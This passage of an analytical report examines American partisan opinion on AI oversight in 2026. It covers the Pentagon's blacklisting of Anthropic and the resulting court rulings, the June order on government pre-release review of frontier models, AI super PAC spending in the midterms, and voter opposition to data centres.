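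If trust depends on who is president, voters are likely to become less wary when their own party takes over, just when their warnings would most influence the government. Democrats were the less sceptical party in 2024, although the main federal action on AI at the time was an executive order that the next president could cancel. A regulator that both parties trusted would therefore be valuable. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency, and 21 percent chose AI companies. The main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so each party's trust in it could depend on who holds the presidency.

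### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start by asking the same question about other regulators. If the share of Democrats lacking confidence in the government to regulate medicines had risen by 15 points between 2024 and 2026, general distrust would probably explain 15 of the 20 points on AI, leaving 5 specific to AI. General distrust would explain very little if confidence in medicine regulation had barely changed.

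Independents who lean towards neither party would help show whether people were responding to policy. They have no party line to follow, so a sharp fall in their confidence after Trump loosened AI rules would suggest that people had noticed the change and disliked it. Pew's published comparison groups leaners with the parties and doesn't report results for these independents separately.

A policy change under the same president would be an even better test. The Trump administration made one in 2026, when it began reviewing frontier models before release, a few months after Pew's February survey. A repeat of Pew's question should show that Democrats' confidence has recovered somewhat if they care mainly about policy, but remains low if they care mainly about who is in charge. Labow reports that 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI in September, but a single reading can't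 show whether the reviews had changed anyone's mind.

An experiment could separate policy from party more cleanly. Researchers would randomly show people one of four descriptions, in which either a Democratic or a Republican president either requires safety tests or leaves testing to companies. Imagine that Democrats' confidence came out as follows:

| Policy | Democratic president | Republican president |
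|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests | 60% | 50% |
| Testing left to companies | 35% | 25% |

In this invented example, the policy makes a difference of 25 points and the president's party makes a difference of 10. The same experiment with Republicans would show whether they also cared more about the tests than about who ordered them.

Researchers need to question the same people repeatedly to learn how individual beliefs develop. Pew recruits from a standing panel, so it could compare the answers of anyone who took both the 2024 and 2026 surveys. That would rule out the possibility that some of the change came from people switching parties and keeping their opinions. For beliefs about AI and work, the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project by Magistro to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. The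 next change of president, due by January 2029, will be a stronger test, particularly if the new president belongs to the other party but keeps the same AI rules.

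## The Trump administration's own controls on AI companies in 2026

The Trump administration wanted states to stop regulating AI, but in 2026 it used federal power to control AI companies. It blacklisted Anthropic as a security risk, forced the company to withdraw two models, and got Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. These actions don't fit a simple partisan split in which Democrats want control over AI and Republicans don't. Trump's change of course could also test whether Republican voters follow their leader.

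### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a human decision.

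Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's head, Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet capable enough for either of the two disputed uses to be safe, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026).

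In a social media post the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then posted that he was having the company labelled a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors had to end all business with it. Neither post cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, leaders from business, national security and civil society objected that such labels exist to keep out foreign adversaries, not to penalize an American firm for keeping its safeguards.

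The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, which Anthropic saw as a contradiction.

### Two meanings of human control

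Each side could claim to be defending human control of AI. For the Pentagon, that meant control by an elected government. Its statement, quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command." Voters choose the president and the Congress that writes the laws of war and surveillance, but they can't remove a private company's managers. If those managers could veto a lawful military operation, a few unelected people would hold power over national defence.

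Anthropic meant to limit what machines may do, no matter who is in office. An elected government can let a machine make the decision to kill, and a president's approval of the weapon doesn't put a person in charge of each attack. Mass surveillance raises a related problem, because AI could let a few officials watch a whole population. That would once have taken a large staff, some of whom might have refused.

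Congress could satisfy both sides by passing a law that requires a human decision before any lethal strike. Elected representatives would then set the limit, so companies wouldn't need to. Without such a law, allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as existing law does. A company's own limits may not last either, because it can change its terms and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor.

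The dispute therefore set one kind of oversight against another. Hegseth asserted the government's authority over a company to remove a restriction on AI, and he offered no new legal restriction to replace it.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled in the company's favour on 27 August. She called the government's actions "illegal and baseless," according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim." MeriTalk, which covers government technology,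 reported that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on a 2018 law about the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so the company could restrict what the military can do with Claude, however good its intentions. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch."

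The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," so she read "manipulate" as covering deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

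The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law in her case. She and the majority disagreed mainly about why the government acted. Lin saw punishment for speech, while the majority saw a contract dispute.

The designation under the 2018 law stands for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

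The judges did not divide strictly by party. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026).

### How the parties took sides

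Trump and Hegseth gave Republican voters an unusually clear party cue, and conservative media added to it. The Western Journal reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei blamed the dispute on Anthropic's refusal to give Trump "dictator-style praise." Amodei apologized for the wording. The article also suggested that Democrats might support him, pointing to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. Readers could learn from the article which side each party was on without learning much about autonomous weapons.

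Anthropic's support was broader outside elected politics. The Clearinghouse's record of the appeal lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Ball, the former White House adviser who supports preemption, also signed a brief for the company.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in the week of the ultimatum, shows where the public was divided. It questioned 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February, two days before Trump's post.

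| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
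| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57% | 29% | 28 points |

Democrats and Republicans agreed completely that a person should decide whether to kill. They disagreed more about who could impose that limit, and most about the government forcing a company to comply. Everyone answered the questions on the same day, so events can't explain the pattern. Ordinary differences over defence might explain some of it, since 35 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons.

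Many respondents held these opinions weakly. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among Republicans who knew of it, 44 percent called the penalties necessary and 39 percent called them overreach.

Two weeks later, the division looked far sharper. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters, conducted from 8 to 12 March, that explained the positions of Anthropic and Hegseth, naming both, and asked which side respondents took. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78 to 4 percent, Republicans chose Hegseth by 62 to 14 percent, and independents chose Anthropic by 60 to 17 percent.

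The two polls are not enough to conclude that Republicans rallied behind Trump between them. The February question did not offer a choice between Hegseth and Anthropic, and it covered only adults who already knew of the dispute. Naming Hegseth in the later poll could have widened the gap even if nobody had changed their mind. The Iran war had also begun in the meantime, which may have made voters more willing to back the military.

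Voters can support Hegseth for reasons other than blind loyalty. Some of Trump's voters told Change Research that a company that takes public money shouldn't dictate how the government uses what it bought. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to use its forks right-handed. This is a version of the argument for control by elected officials, and a voter could hold it under any president.

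Other Republicans seem to have had mixed feelings. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll from 6 to 8 March in which 52 percent of Republicans said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. That is close to one of Anthropic's two limits. Since 62 percent sided with Hegseth in the other poll, at least 14 percent would have held both views, though this is a rough estimate because the polls used different samples. These voters might forgive their own side for weakening a safeguard they want.

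Partisanship may also have shaped Democrats' views. Most Democrats distrusted AI companies, yet 78 percent sided with one against the defence secretary. They may have done so because they cared about autonomous weapons or because they were glad to see someone stand up to Trump. A poll in which a Democratic defence secretary made the same demand would help to separate these motives.

### The June order on access to new models

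While the case was in court, the administration began to control AI models for another reason, officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House planned to sign an executive order in late May but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a slightly weaker version on 2 June.

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process in stages:

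1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking and other cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
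4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order describes the framework as voluntary and states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence to release a model.

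Trump's own camp was divided over AI testing. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one observer who considered the order a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety and a loss for those allied with Sacks, who wanted faster development. The observer thought the order was a mistake because it was a step toward licensing.

### Two withdrawn models and a delayed release

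Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available counterpart. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Americans also lost access, because Anthropic had to take both models off the market until 1 July.

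The legal basis was weak, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One theory treated a foreigner's possible access to a model's future answers as an export, although the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had said that potential access does not count. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden administration rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in 2025.

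The next company affected was OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

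### Why critics call this licensing

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sells a product. No law gives the president this power over AI models, and Just Security, a site on law and national security, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit created without such a law. So the claim is that the administration got the effect of licensing by other means.

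In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government now decides which models need review, who gets them early and, in practice, when the public may have them. The action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased officials. OpenAI then agreed to a request it could legally have refused, and waited for approval. Conner concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

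The Center for American Progress, a liberal group, opposes Trump on most issues, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, called the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the limits on GPT-5.6 showed that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

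The government made Anthropic withdraw models that people were already using, while it asked OpenAI to delay a launch, which it did for only twelve days. Given the earlier dispute, officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because they disliked it. Conner raises this suspicion but concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

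"Licensing" may also be too strong a word. The record is only one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, and a permit system normally has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Critics object in large part because these are missing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called this the worst version of licensing because officials acted after release and followed no clear rules.

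Secrecy makes the system hard to judge. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who may see it. He had earlier imagined a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders would have had no way to check.

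Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He is a liberal critic of Trump, but he supports a power Trump has already used, and they disagree about the checks on it. Trump, a Republican, has also gone further than Biden, whose 2023 order Conner describes as containing only two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small by comparison.

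### Did Republican voters move with Trump?

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, which he said hindered innovation. In June 2026 he introduced his own government review of AI models. If Republican voters take their views on AI from him, their support for such reviews should have risen.

The poll closest to the order was the AI Policy Institute's, taken about a week later on 10 and 11 June. It asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported support from 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents. But the institute's own crosstabs put support 2 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The partisan gap is therefore uncertain, but nearly two-thirds of Republicans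 supported review in both versions.

No comparable earlier poll is available, so this result can't show whether Republicans changed their views. It also couldn't capture any reaction to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which began the day after the poll ended. The margin of error for Republicans alone is about 7 points, so even if the institute had asked the same question in May, support would have had to change by about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance.

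*Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test of developers. The July survey came after the order and the export controls, but without an earlier survey for comparison, it too can't show that they had any effect.

Annenberg asked the same question before and after June, but it was about whether the government had done too little on AI in general. The answers don't show whether people followed Trump. A Republican who had adopted his view might say "too little" because they now thought AI needed more control, or "about the right amount" because they thought Trump had dealt with it.

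The earlier Demand Progress and Fox News polls do show that most Republicans wanted AI rules before Trump began reviewing models. Trump may have moved closer to his own voters, although the alarm over Mythos is a more obvious reason for the order. Either way, most Republicans could support the review without giving up anything they believed. Hegseth's demand was a harder test of loyalty, because it put party leaders at odds with a limit on machines that four in five Republicans supported.

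## AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Supporters and opponents of strict AI rules both spent heavily on the 2026 elections for Congress, and both backed candidates from each party. The parties were more clearly divided over data centres, which many Democrats campaigned against and Trump defended.

### Two networks, each with an arm for both parties

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

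Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the Public First network but stipulated that none of it could go to elections. This condition may matter less than it appears to, since a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining funds for campaigns. Anthropic's head, Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

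Each network runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Sledge traces this approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, punishing candidates who wanted rules it disliked and helping possible allies in both parties. Working with both parties makes sense for an industry because it needs votes from both to pass most laws and allies in office whichever party wins.

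This arrangement makes AI oversight less likely to become a partisan issue. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama and $263,000 to help Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in his. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado. Republicans helped by donors who favour safeguards have some reason not to treat safeguards as a Democratic cause. The effect on voters is probably smaller, because few people who see a Public First advertisement will know what the group wants.

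Some smaller groups did send party cues. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and $810,000 on Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Both lost. In Kansas, the group bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two prominent left-wing politicians, would try to regulate it "for their benefit." Republicans who saw the advertisement would have learned that the other side wants to regulate AI.

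### A Democratic primary in New York

The most expensive fight over AI was within the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI developers, ran in the June primary for the nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

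Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore little evidence of whether Democratic voters want strict oversight. It is also little evidence that the attacks worked, since Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much super PAC money on his side as against him.

The spending may have had more effect on other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in attack ads, and that another network might spend even more in defence. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

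### A Senate race in South Carolina

In South Carolina, the argument was between the two parties. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Stan calls this the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

The nickname was part of a broader attack. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as the president's puppet, more interested in promoting his data centre than in lowering people's living costs. Andrews had tied a new issue to disputes over Trump and prices that already divided the parties. Jacobson and colleagues saw state legislators do something similar when debate over a bill on algorithms became an argument about race or crime.

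No one can tell from one race whether the attack decided the result. Republicans lost seats that year in places where AI money played little part. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI spending fight lost. Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but some Republicans it backed also lost, including Marques, who ran in a district redrawn to favour his party. Being a Republican seems to have mattered more in November than which network paid for the advertisements.

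### How much the AI industry spent

Published totals range from about $50 million to $250 million because they count different things.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| Stan | $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole election cycle |
| White | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

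The two larger figures, $79 million and $250 million, are compatible, since Stan took the $79 million from a tracker that White runs. According to White's *Election results*, the tracker covers both industries, and on election night it showed $133.8 million of primary spending and $112 million of general election spending, or about $246 million in all. Subtracting $79 million from $250 million leaves roughly $170 million, most of it presumably from cryptocurrency groups. More than $64 million of that went into the Ohio Senate race, in a failed attempt to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

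Sledge's figure and Stan's differ by about $28 million. Leading the Future's general election spending accounts for around $10 million of that. Bot Mutiny gives $7.4 million for this spending, but only up to 26 October, so the network probably spent the difference in the last days of the campaign. The rest of the $28 million would be Public First's general election spending and spending by smaller groups such as Alliance for a Better Future.

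Figures for individual races differ too. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while Stan's two sums add up to about $23 million. For Graham, White counted nearly $4.1 million, Newsweek $4.5 million and Stan $4.8 million. Late filings and different views of which committees belong to a network could explain these gaps. By any count, the Bores primary accounted for about two-fifths of the networks' spending on all primaries.

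Combining AI and cryptocurrency spending can also mislead people about strategy. Nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, according to White, but Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The large sums spent on close contests came from cryptocurrency groups. The AI groups mostly stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress, where supporting a candidate would have meant helping one party. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

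### What voters decided about data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures connected with data centres, and in 40 of them the side that wanted limits won. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. News reports often shortened these results to 40 rejections, although 27 of the measures passed.

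The 27 successful measures included:

- five complete bans and twelve partial ones, some of which apply only to large sites
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two requirements for voters to approve large developments
- two non-binding statements of opposition in Illinois

Ohio, which Trump carried in 2024, held 21 of the 41 US ballot votes on data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

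Opposition was probably stronger in many of these places than in the country as a whole, because a town usually votes on data centres when a company wants to build one there or residents have organized against it. Still, a statewide poll in October by Bowling Green State University found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

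None of the measures covered testing AI models or who can shut them down. Data centre bans could slow AI development if enough places adopted them, but a company that builds elsewhere would face no extra scrutiny of its models.

### Republicans turned against data centres too

Opposition to new local data centres grew quickly during the year. In both of its 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area. The table shows the percentages opposed.

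| Group | February–March | June–July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57 | 69 | +12 |
| Independents | 51 | 53 | +2 |
| Republicans | 39 | 54 | +15 |

After allowing for weighting, the margin of error is about 7 points for the Democratic rise and 8 for the Republican one, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The gap between the parties narrowed from 18 points to 15, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Strong opposition to a local data centre also grew, from 24 to 36 percent among Republicans and from 37 to 54 percent among Democrats.

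Most respondents took both Annenberg surveys. Among them, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95 percent confidence interval, 9.0 to 16.1), so a different mix of respondents can't account for the rise.

Republicans moved this way even though Trump was promoting AI as a pillar of the economy, which suggests that they weren't simply taking their views from him. In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor," as Newsweek reports. In a survey that month, University of Massachusetts researchers found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities, as they report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The wording may have differed from Annenberg's, so the two surveys don't form a trend, but a majority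 of Republicans was still opposed.

Other Republican leaders sent different signals, which made Trump's easier to ignore. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data centre permits. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) suggests that Trump was perhaps the only national politician still speaking well of data centres.

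Voters can also judge a data centre without a party's help more easily than they can judge a rule on testing models. They can see the building, hear its cooling system and read their electricity bills. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. Party cues may have more influence on views of frontier AI rules, because few voters have personal experience to weigh against those cues.

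In Congress, the parties were much further apart on data centres than on oversight. Newsweek scored every member from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These scores partly conflict with the NOTUS count, which found most Republicans positive towards AI and most Democrats critical. Members may agree on particular rules even if their general attitudes to AI differ, or Newsweek's averages may obscure differences between members.

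### Whether Democrats own the issue

Democrats seem to have gained an advantage on AI data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic lead on the issue among voters in battleground races. Hart Research conducted the exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful.

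Polls differ on whether voters favor Democrats on AI overall. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for the party among 1,074 likely voters, but neither the New York Times/Siena poll that month nor the AP-NORC poll in October found such a lead. Support for regulation is clearer. Rasmussen found that 64 percent of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, while 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market. Support for regulation was 61 percent in March, so the increase could easily be chance.

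A lead in one year is also weak evidence that a party owns an issue, since reputations like the Republicans' on taxes last for decades. In the autumn of 2026, Democrats were ahead on many issues. Rasmussen Reports also found them leading on national security, usually a Republican strength, and 8 points ahead in the race for Congress. Voters who were unhappy with Republicans in general may have preferred Democrats on almost any issue. Democrats would have a better claim to own the issue of AI if they kept their lead on it after losing their lead on other issues.

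The evidence so far supports, at most, a Democratic advantage on data centres. Many voters have not decided which party they trust on AI, and there is hardly any evidence that they associate testing or human control of AI with Democrats in particular.

### AI's effect and the general swing

Exit polls suggest that AI mattered a great deal. Stanciuc reports that in the NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

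Polls that let people name any number of major factors exaggerate the weight of each issue. When NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent chose AI data centres. *Reason* argues that this was still a large change from 2024, when nobody would have named them. It also argues that the main worry about data centres is electricity prices, which are part of the cost of living, the most common answer. A voter angry about a power bill may therefore have been voting on both issues.

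The breadth of the Democratic gains points to national causes. By 5 November, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. They had added members in 54 chambers in 33 states, while Republicans had added none, according to Bonatesta. Local fights over data centres can't explain such a uniform swing. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists other reasons to expect a Democratic victory: high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. CBS News (2026) similarly concluded from exit polls that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026.

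Some evidence even suggests the issue did not help the Democrats who relied on it. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine's explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have used the message more often. In either case, the comparison doesn't show that the advertisements lost anyone votes.

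Evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Newsweek counted 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election and found that 13 of them, or 87 percent, had records favourable to AI. That figure is hard to interpret without the share among Republicans who won. If 87 percent of all House Republicans had such records, the losers would be typical. Republicans in close districts were also likely to lose in a bad year for their party, whatever they thought of AI.

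Researchers could better estimate how data centres affected the vote by comparing neighbouring districts with similar voting histories, some with a planned data centre and some without. If, for example, Democrats gained 8 points in districts with a planned data centre and 6 points in the others, data centres might explain about 2 points of the swing. Until someone makes that comparison, it is reasonable to think that data centres helped Democrats in some close races, but not that Democrats won Congress because of them.

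In exit polls, most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This resembles forgiveness, the last step in the argument about partisan oversight, but it is a weak example because many of these voters cared more about other issues, and some had a Republican candidate who agreed with them about data centres.

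### What party leaders have said since

Democrats have treated the election as a reason to act on AI. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas," according to Stanciuc. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents, once they run congressional committees. Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, called the revolt against data centres "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" in American politics.

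The new Democratic officials in Texas have narrower plans. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centres worth a projected $3.3 billion. Democrats who took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans also ran on hard-line positions, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These plans would regulate how data centres affect their surroundings. The federal bills that Trahan, Schiff and others put forward by early December address the power to inspect or stop AI models.

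The Massachusetts researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda in Congress. That incentive could speed up work on oversight, but it could make AI rules look like a Democratic project, especially if the party presents a vote against data centres as a vote for its own safety bills. Republicans could make that less likely by proposing their own safeguards, as Moran has urged.

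## How climate change became a party issue and genetically modified food did not

Climate change and genetically modified food both reached American politics as technical subjects that few voters understood. In both cases scientists had evidence, large companies had money at stake, and activists wanted new rules. Democrats and Republicans now disagree deeply about climate change and hardly at all about genetically modified food, so the two histories are useful for judging whether AI oversight could become partisan.

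Gallup has asked the same question about global warming since 1997. The table shows the percentages of respondents who said its effects had already begun. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) provides the figures for 1997 and 2008, *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) provides the other figures from 2001 to 2010, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* provides the latest.

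| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46 | 47 | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
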